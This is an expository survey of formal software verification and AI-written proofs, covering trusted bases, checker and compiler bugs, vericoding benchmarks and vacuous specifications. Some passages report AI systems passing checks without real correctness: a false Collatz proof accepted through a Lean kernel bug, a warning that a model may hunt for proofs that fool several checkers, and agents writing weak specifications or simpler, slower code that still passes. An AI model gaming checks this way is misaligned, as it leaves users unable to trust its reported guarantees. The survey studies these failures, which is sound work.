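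Suppose a function returns the difference between the largest and smallest elements of a list. If the proof treats integers as unlimited in size, it is easy to show that the result is never negative. With signed 32-bit integers, the elements 2,000,000,000 and -2,000,000,000 can give a result of -294,967,296, because the true difference is too large to store. Verus guards against this by requiring a proof that machine arithmetic does not overflow.

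The gap is wider when a person or an AI rewrites the program in the language of a proof assistant. If the rewritten version differs from the original, a proof about one may be false of the other. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it establishes whether the code is correct.

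#### Faults around verified code

*An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs, many with serious consequences, found by reading and testing the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. In each system, several computers cooperate over a network. Most of the wrong assumptions behind the bugs concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as what the network or the file system would do. The study is old and covers only three systems, so it can't show how often verified software fails today, but it suggests that testers should start with that boundary.

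A dispute from early 2026 shows that the word "verified" can leave unclear what has been proved. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its code as formally verified. Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that proofs can remove entire classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase, so that reviewers can concentrate on the unverified parts. The company also promised to make its documentation clearer. Cryspen's account of what proofs do is reasonable, but customers can benefit only if they know which parts of the code and which properties the proofs cover. Keles proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the properties proved.

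#### Faults in the checkers

The checkers have had faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove False. Lean's developers, led by de Moura, pushed a fix an hour after receiving a small example of the bug.

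Running a second, independent checker is the usual protection against such bugs. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. A false proof is still much less likely to pass two checkers with different faults than one, though this protection is weaker if a capable model is searching for a proof that passes both.

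Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that one of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that its rules never lead to a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checks the proof, which assumes that a standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still make it give a wrong result, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Someone who runs both versions would miss an error only if it affected both in the same way.

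Faults outside the kernel can mislead users too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a bug in a Lean function that cuts up text to make a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem appear to have been checked. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) therefore recommends further tests of AI-generated Lean code before anyone trusts a claim that it has been checked.

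#### A search that found little

Some verification tools have performed well. One is Alive2, which checks optimisations in LLVM, a collection of compiler components that many programming languages use. It compares a function before and after an optimisation and uses a solver to try to prove or refute that the change was correct. By design, it misses some bugs because it examines loops only up to some number of passes (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, *Alive2*, 2021).

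Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, searched for more cases where Alive2 accepts a wrong optimisation. LLVM makes few wrong optimisations to test with, so they generated random functions, changed each one slightly, and ran both versions. They kept the pairs that behaved differently. Any of these pairs that Alive2 accepted as equivalent was a false accept.

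The other evidence came from Minotaur, a program that searches for faster replacements for pieces of code. It gives Alive2 a huge number of candidates to check, most of them wrong. If Alive2 accepted a wrong one, it would end up in a compiled program, whose own tests would have a decent chance of exposing the error.

Regehr and Livinskii summarise their findings as "Not much!", which is good evidence for Alive2 on the kinds of code they tried. They are still unsure about features that neither method exercises much, such as the attributes a programmer can attach to a function.

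### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that part of the trusted base can never be eliminated, because no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. A proof concerns abstract objects, such as an algorithm or a program running on a machine defined by axioms. When a physical computer runs the program, the result depends on its circuits, and only observation can show whether they behave as the axioms require.

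The article provoked angry replies. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, who worked on the experiment with 27 programmers, wrote a letter accusing Fetzer of misunderstanding the field's aims. People who worked on verification did not think they were proving theorems about physical computers. The logician Jon Barwise saw the problem as common to all applied mathematics, since an engineer who calculates the strength of a bridge also reasons about a model. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic to Fetzer because they thought the public image of verification differed from what specialists privately believed.

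Fetzer is right that an unconditional guarantee is impossible. His objection does little to weaken a guarantee that rests on assumptions, as long as people state them. The objection also does not favour learned verifiers, because the reliability of a score computed from a program's text depends just as much on the computer that later runs the program.

A proof helps in practice when the assumptions it still relies on are safer than the ones it removes. For `largest`, they usually are, because the processor has run other programs for years, while the new function may never have run. The objection is stronger when the specification describes the outside world, which *Formal Verification is Overrated* emphasises is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, proving that a function picks the highest dose a formula permits doesn't protect patients if the formula is wrong about them.

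Assumptions about real machines are empirical, so people can test them. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers also use fuzzing, which feeds a program many damaged or unusual inputs. Fuzzing can reveal whether the checker's compiled C code behaves as the proof assumes, though it adds nothing to the proof itself. The developers also fuzzed an existing checker that lacked such a proof and found several bugs, three of which allow a malformed certificate to trigger an invalid memory access. The smallest such certificate is 180 bytes long.

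### Proving the compiled program

A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. A proof about the source of `largest` would remain valid even if a compiler bug made the compiled function return the wrong number. In *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) found 46 previously unknown bugs in the part of LLVM that produces code for 64-bit ARM processors, each of which could cause the compiler to turn a correct program into a wrong one.

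One way to guard against compiler bugs is to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Another way is to compile the program first and prove properties of the resulting machine code, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

At that level, a specification has to describe registers and memory instead of a list *xs*. On a RISC-V processor, a specification of `largest` would have to state that one register holds the memory address of the first number, another holds the count, and the numbers occupy the memory from that address onwards. When the function returns, a particular register must contain the largest number. The specification must also require the function to leave other memory alone and return to the right place in the calling code.

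*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The paper's theorems cover the exact file that the compiler and linker produced, so the trusted base excludes both tools. It still includes a model of a complete RISC-V computer, with its processor cores, shared memory and devices.

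| What must be right | Source code, solver | Source code, proof assistant | Machine code, proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and stated assumptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solver and translation into formulas | Yes | No | No |
| Kernel of the proof assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model of the programming language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compiler and linker | Yes | Yes, unless proved correct | No |
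| Formal model of the processor and its surroundings | No | No, unless the compiler proof uses one | Yes |
| Physical machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model of the processor can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model and found a bug in it. Processors keep a table that records which areas of memory are in use, and they mark an entry when a program uses that area. In the model, one core could mark an entry that another core had just cleared, which restored the entry. The model's developers agreed that this was a bug. When an agent later ported the proofs to Lean, it found that the Lean version of the model handled "and" and "or" incorrectly. For "A and B", it evaluated B even when A was false, so any changes B made to the machine's state took effect.

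Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the table bug because they could not complete part of their proof. The opposite error, in which a model rules out some bad behaviour that real processors allow, would be more dangerous. It would make the proof easier, and only comparing the model with real hardware would reveal it.

A proof about a program that runs on an operating system also needs a model of the operating system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program for x86 processors from launch to exit. The proof assumes that the program runs on a particular processor, that Linux never refuses certain memory requests, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash in its start-up code, before its main part begins.

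A proof about machine code applies only to the specific file that was verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These were RISC-V versions built with a compact C library called musl, but most people run such libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger C library. Leip reports that the routine for checking whether two pieces of text are equal compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions in musl, while the version glibc selected on an x86 machine has 316.

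Leip argues that machine-code proofs still greatly reduce the trusted base, because a complete model of the processor is smaller than one of a programming language and can be used for programs in any language. Keles agrees that this is progress but considers the remaining base huge, because it includes the behaviour of both the processor and Linux processes. The two positions are compatible. A shared model is worth testing thoroughly because every proof that uses it benefits, but an undetected error affects all those proofs.

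Machine-code proofs also break easily, because a small edit to the source can change instructions and addresses throughout the compiled file. In the 1970s, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted program verification partly because programs inevitably change (*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*). Gavran (2026) attributes the current revival of interest largely to AI, partly because it makes verification faster (*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*). For xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours of each change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have wanted to do that work.

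## How much AI-written code can be proved, and whether proving improves it

For decades, the main practical objection to proving programs correct was the effort it took. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code.

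In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. Models sometimes produce nonsense, but this does little harm in a proof because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Proofs have since become much cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the size of the program and on what the proof has to show.

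### Single functions

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program meets it. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a description in English. Most of their tasks need fewer than 100 lines, often for a single function. A model usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

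The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. The headline results of 82% of tasks solved in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Some of the difference between languages is due to how much must be proved in each. Dafny's integers have no maximum size, for example, while Verus requires a proof that machine arithmetic does not overflow. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had trained more on Lean proofs about mathematics than on Lean proofs about code.

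They then read a random sample of the successes. In roughly 9% of them, the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. The proofs in these cases were valid, but the models had solved different tasks from the ones intended.

VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of them. Bursuc and colleagues included the same tasks in their collection, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 15.3%, although the set-ups differed. Models were already improving quickly at tasks where the code was given and only the proof was missing. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

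### From functions to whole projects

A program made of several functions is harder to prove than the same functions one at a time. Suppose a function `spread` subtracts the smallest element of a list from the largest, which it finds by calling `largest`. A verifier such as Dafny checks each function separately, so when it checks `spread`, it uses only the postcondition of `largest`, not its code. If that postcondition doesn't require the result to be in the list, `largest` may still pass its own check, but the proof of `spread` fails. Someone then has to strengthen the specification of `largest`, which had seemed finished.

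Models that did well on single functions did far worse on DafnyCOMP, a 2025 benchmark of programs whose functions depend on each other. This was partly because the specifications the models wrote for one function did not support the proofs of the functions that called it.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on whole projects, with 43 tasks built from real software, 30 from Python code and 13 from code in verification languages. For each task, people had already fixed the data types, which functions the project must provide, and the specifications. There were 2,705 specifications across all the tasks. The agent had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove every specification in Lean. In a second version, it received working code and had to write only the proofs.

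| Agent's model | Tasks solved, code and proofs | Tasks solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so they might have solved more tasks with a longer limit. Ten tasks were not solved by any agent in either version.

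The strongest agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. All its failures were in 16 projects, nine of which had more than ten specifications left unproved. If the failures had been spread at random, the agent would have completed almost no projects, because the average project has 63 specifications.

Ye and colleagues found that a project's missing proofs usually depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not discovered. With such an invariant, the agent can prove a lemma, an intermediate theorem that other proofs can use. In the typical solved task, lemmas made up nearly three quarters of the proof text, and in 80 of the 82 solutions at least two specifications shared a lemma. Specifications that needed long chains of lemmas were the hardest to prove. To compare them, the researchers took specifications from projects that the strongest agent had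 solved and checked the results of other runs. When agents also wrote the code, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no lemma, but 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

Proofs were sometimes easier when agents could choose the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. These agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. A specification that does not mention running time allows this, so code that is easy to prove can be worse for its users.

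In 17 other cases, an agent succeeded with the code it was given but failed when it had to write its own. The agents usually settled on their code in the first half of the run. When a proof got stuck, they kept working on it and seldom changed the code.

Vero excludes most concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, and does not test whether agents can keep proofs working as a project changes. Its tasks also start from human-reviewed specifications, which ordinary projects don't have.

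### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and the company Theorem worked around the lack of specifications by using existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library and fails if anything crashes. A test can also assert, for example, that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

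EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the project turned such tests into theorems. Each theorem covers one compiled test program, including its library code, and states that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work covered 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

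Deriving specifications from tests saves human work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes the general idea as a specification generator. People define once how to produce a specification for each task of a certain kind, so their effort doesn't grow with the number of tasks. *lf-lean* used this to translate Rocq code into Lean, with a proof that each translation was correct, and Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification.

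OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but that isn't necessary if Rocq's kernel, which checks the proofs, is sound.

#### Bugs and limits

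The project also exposed bugs, because a proof can't succeed on a program that violates the theorem. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Where Claude had to change the code to complete a proof, the theorem applies to the repaired version and doesn't protect people who use the old one.

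The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. OpenNET lists several risks outside this model, including errors from multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. The theorems also cover only what the fuzz tests do, so they prove nothing about a library function that no test calls.

The property being proved is often weak. The version of `largest` that starts from zero never crashes, so an agent could prove a no-crash theorem about it. The theorem would be false only if the fuzz test asserted that the result must be an element of the list.

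Claude also proved some stronger properties in the same project. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Since that description could be wrong, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

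Ten other agents built a zlib implementation, lean-zip, and proved it in Lean. In a post about the project, the blogger kirancodes asks what "verified as correct" means for it. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This rules out lost data, a serious fault in a compression library, but it would also hold for a compressor that never made a file smaller.

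### Proving security properties of Signal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project worked on less code but proved much more about it. The code was libsignal, the library that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the library's core protections down to the machine instructions.

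*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance and a team of other agents then writes the proofs without human help. The system uses a formal model of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture that most phones use. It accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that the proof establishes the approved specification, so these agents, like the producer in proof-carrying code, cannot replace a difficult property with an easier one.

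The agents proved four kinds of protection:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker who watches two people start a conversation cannot learn the secret key they agree on.
- Authentication: an attacker cannot pass off messages as coming from somebody else.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

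Cryptographers had long studied properties like these for protocols, the rules for exchanging messages. But a programming mistake can undermine a sound protocol. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

Some of the proofs are symbolic, meaning that they treat the cryptography as perfect. They assume an attacker can intercept, copy and alter messages but can never decrypt one without the key, so they would miss a weakness in the encryption method itself. The project also includes computational proofs, in which an attacker may try to guess or calculate a key. These proofs put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

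Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the project took four weeks. Schock also describes a test in which the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, because agents can also fail to prove things that are true. Two bugs are too few to show how often the system would catch a new one.

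EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the theorems are about a small program built from libsignal that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. They don't cover all of libsignal or the rest of the Signal app, such as the screen where the user reads a decrypted message.

### How much of the cost is left

| Project | Code | Length of proof | Time | What the proof shows |
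|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years | The operating system's core follows its specification |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 compiled test programs | About 180 million lines | A few weeks | No crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Signal | One compiled program | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks | Secrecy and authentication, under stated assumptions |

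The paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues has nine authors, so the four-week Signal project took 36 person-weeks if all of them worked on it full-time, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, is a closer match to seL4 in size and purpose, and it took 102 days, including the time to build the framework for it. The comparison is rough because these projects proved different things. It also leaves out the price of running the AI models and the years that other researchers spent on proof assistants and processor models. Still, the labour of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to assume that a program of a few thousand lines is too expensive to verify.

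The effort needed to decide what to prove has fallen less than the effort needed to prove it. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions, three times the length of seL4's C code. People have to review those lines because an error there could make a valid proof misleading. Tolmach and Klaus, who sell verification services, have seen the same change in their own work. They write that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

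They also point out that a formal model can be useful before anyone completes a proof. Programmers can run the model alongside the real code and look for inputs that produce different results. This makes the effort less risky, because a team that gives up on the proof still has a better way to test its code.

Some kinds of software remain hard to prove correct. The OSS-Fuzz theorems exclude multithreaded programs, and Vero includes few concurrent ones. The processor also affects the difficulty. Leip notes that x86, which most servers and many laptops use, is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

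### Whether a proof attempt finds more bugs

A proof gives assurance about finished code, but writing one can also improve the code by forcing somebody to consider cases that tests miss. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate the functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving theorems about it. A function counted as done only after a second agent approved the work.

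By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered 16% of CPython. Although its theorems are about the Lean copies, the project led to 418 reports of bugs in CPython itself. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary Python code.

Counts like this one show that proof work finds bugs, but not that it finds more than other methods would for the same money. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is more informative because it compares four ways of finding logic bugs with language models. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without causing a crash, so automatic tools tend to miss it. The simplest of the four methods worked best.

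Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, names code review and informal correctness proofs as the two best methods for finding bugs. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code is correct, and any step it cannot justify may point to a bug. The researchers asked Claude to argue in this way that Rust's safe code is really safe. Claude found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has released it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

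Finding bugs may therefore depend more on the reasoning behind a proof than on the proof itself. The difference matters when no bug turns up, because a finished informal proof is only a learned verifier's prediction that the code is correct.

### Telling an agent to use formal tools

Luu, in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, tested whether telling a coding agent to use formal methods produces better code. Every agent had to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust, with one of 26 variations in the prompt. Nine of these named formal tools, such as Lean 4, Verus, TLA+ and the bounded model checker Kani. Others asked for fuzzing, property-based tests or test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code it checks. One just told the agent to make no mistakes, and the default gave no extra instruction.

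The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced. Luu ran each variation 80 times at medium effort and 80 at very high effort, and counted the programs that passed every hidden test.

Luu predicted in advance a 52% chance that formal methods would do no better than the rest, a 55% chance that test-driven development would do worse, and a 95% chance that "Make no mistakes" would not beat the default. Luu considers formal methods effective in skilled hands, but expected good testing to do about as well on a problem this simple. Confidence in the first two predictions was low because Luu was unsure what the agents would do when told to use a technique.

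None of the instructions made a dramatic difference, and agents with no extra instruction did well above average. At very high effort, fuzzing and property-based tests did slightly better on average than formal methods. At medium effort, the results were mixed. Test-driven development did poorly, as predicted.

Small differences between individual instructions mean little here, because if half the programs are perfect, chance alone typically moves the score of an 80-run group by about six percentage points. Among 26 equally good instructions, the highest-scoring one would probably finish about 11 points above the average by chance.

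Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. Those told to use property-based tests often generated completely random inputs, which the program rejected at once, or checked something trivial. Agents also wrote poor ordinary tests. For example, to test a feature that combines four streams of data, they would supply four identical streams, so the test could not detect that the program had mixed up their order.

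Some of the formal tools also didn't fit the task well. A proof in Lean would cover a Lean version of the program, not the Rust code. Verus works on Rust directly, but an agent still has to decide what "correct" means for a Zstd decoder and write that as a specification.

The experiment was limited to one model and mainly one task, although Luu saw similar results in 40 runs per variation on IMAP, a standard for reading email. Luu also kept the prompts naive on purpose, to see what an agent does for somebody with no expertise in testing. Better guidance may help. A short set of instructions that Luu wrote to steer agents away from their usual bad habits did reasonably well, but three longer guides that the agent had recommended did worse than average.

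These results are compatible with the success of the Signal project, where people approved the properties before the agents started proving them. Luu's agents had to choose the properties themselves, so most of their proofs had little bearing on whether the decoder worked.

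## Whether a proved specification says what the user meant

With a proof, trust in the code depends on the specification. This helps if the specification is short and a careful person wrote it. But a language model now often writes the specification along with the code and the proof, so the guarantee depends on how well the model interpreted the request.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Each specification below is a faulty attempt to describe `largest`, the function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. In every case, a verifier would accept a wrong program.

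| Fault | Specification | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | The list is not empty. | Always return 12. |
| Postcondition too weak | The result is at least 0. | Always return 0. |
| Precondition too narrow | The list is in increasing order. | Return the last element. |
| Impossible assumptions | The list is not empty, and its length is 0. | Any program. |

A specification is vacuous if wrong programs satisfy it because it is too weak or its assumptions contradict each other. If a specification has no postcondition, Dafny still checks that loops terminate and that the program reads only valid list positions. The program that always returns 12 passes these checks, so Dafny verifies it without checking whether its answer is correct.

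A weak postcondition is harder to notice, especially if it has a reassuring name. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example along these lines:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |xs| > 0             // precondition
  ensures MaxCorrect(result)    // postcondition
{ result := 0; }
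```

For [5, 3, 7], this program returns 0. Dafny accepts it because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result not be negative.

A proof can mislead if the postcondition is too weak or the precondition is too strict. A precondition that is too strict excludes inputs the user will supply, so the proof doesn't cover them. *Verus-SpecGym* gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before. This excludes valid lists such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], so a program that fails whenever a number repeats could still have a valid proof. Omitting preconditions is safer. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model replaced all the stated conditions on the input with `True`. A proof would then have to cover inputs that the task excludes, which may be impossible, but it would also cover every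 valid input.

Impossible assumptions are the extreme case, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, the deliberately wrong reasoning step that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the false claim became provable. When the step contained the correct value, Kimina correctly declared *x* to be a real number.

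A specification can also contradict itself for only some inputs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a search function whose specification requires the returned position to lie strictly between two given positions. If a program calls the function with positions 0 and 1, this reasonable-looking requirement is impossible to meet, because no whole number lies between them. Dafny then proves that the function found the number 45 in the list [42, 43], and by default it gives no warning.

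Sometimes the fault lies in a definition that the specification borrows. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to state in Lean that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but does not contain the identity, so the agent's statement was false even though it looked like a faithful translation. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 for faithfulness.

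Finally, the specification may be right while the formal model of the program is wrong. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* gives an example from ZooKeeper, software that helps groups of computers coordinate. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from another server, it overwrites that server's old vote. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both votes, so a proof about elections in that model would be based on votes that the real system had discarded.

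### *Verified but Vacuous*

Researchers often summarise a verification system with one number, the share of its programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty and colleagues argue that this number hides three separate ways to fail:

- Acceptance: the verifier rejects the proof.
- Binding: the verifier accepts the proof, but no postcondition refers to the specification.
- Fidelity: a postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification does not capture the request.

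The binding test applies to systems that keep the specification and the program in separate files. To pass, at least one postcondition in the program must mention a function or predicate from the specification file. The test only checks the text, so it takes less than a hundredth of a second per component.

They applied this test to their own reproduction of a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Their reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have replaced, on tasks from three sets of short programming problems.

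| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that names the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The difference between 99.1% and 1.9% is weak evidence of how well models write specifications, because the reproduced system never asked for postconditions. The example in its prompt was a method without one, followed by a few expected test results. Dafny assumes these results hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the way people measure such systems, not the system itself.

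They also warn that a postcondition can fail the binding test without being empty. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` fully determines the answer but fails the test because it names nothing in the specification file. Conversely, a postcondition would pass if it named a predicate from that file that is always true.

On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the basic tests, though their proofs contributed almost nothing to this result. Programs with a postcondition passed less often (80.2%) than those without (94.2%). The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing specifications makes code worse.

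#### Certificates that pass the binding test

Vempaty and colleagues then examined VCG, their system, which rejects any component that fails the binding test. They ran hidden tests on programs in which every component had an accepted proof tied to the specification. On MBPP-Rust, a benchmark they released, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed. On part of another benchmark, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

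A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The researchers did not work out how many failures each one caused.

A further check looked more directly at the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both the proof and the hidden tests. For 535 (40.7%), the precondition matched the benchmark's own and the postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The other 781 programs were probably correct, but their proofs had not established what the task required. Someone who used those specifications to check a later version of the code could accept a wrong program.

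All these results come from one model, and VCG's developers had an interest in how VCG performed. But the finding counts against their system, because its certificates were less informative than they appeared. The developers recommend that anyone who publishes an acceptance rate also report a measure of binding or fidelity, preferably both.

### How often models write faithful specifications

Models do better when asked for a specification. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five models, none of them current, write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions, using four different systems. Verus accepted 7,081 results that contained the required function. Only 104 of these, or 1.5%, had a precondition that nothing satisfies or a postcondition that is always true.

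Partial failures were much more common. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated postcondition required the result to have the right length but did not require it to be in the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it permitted [9].

Wang and colleagues looked for such faults by testing for vacuity, trying each specification on concrete cases, and using Verus to compare it with a reference specification. Of the accepted results, 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% failed at least one. For the rest, the checks were incomplete. But a comparison may fail because Verus can't prove the two specifications equivalent, even if they are, and for more than half of the flagged results a failed comparison was the only evidence of a fault. About 24% of accepted results had firmer evidence, usually a specific case that the specification gets wrong.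 The true rate of faulty specifications is probably between 24% and 54%.

The reference specifications had faults too. A review of 61 suspicious ones found probable defects in 36. After the researchers repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

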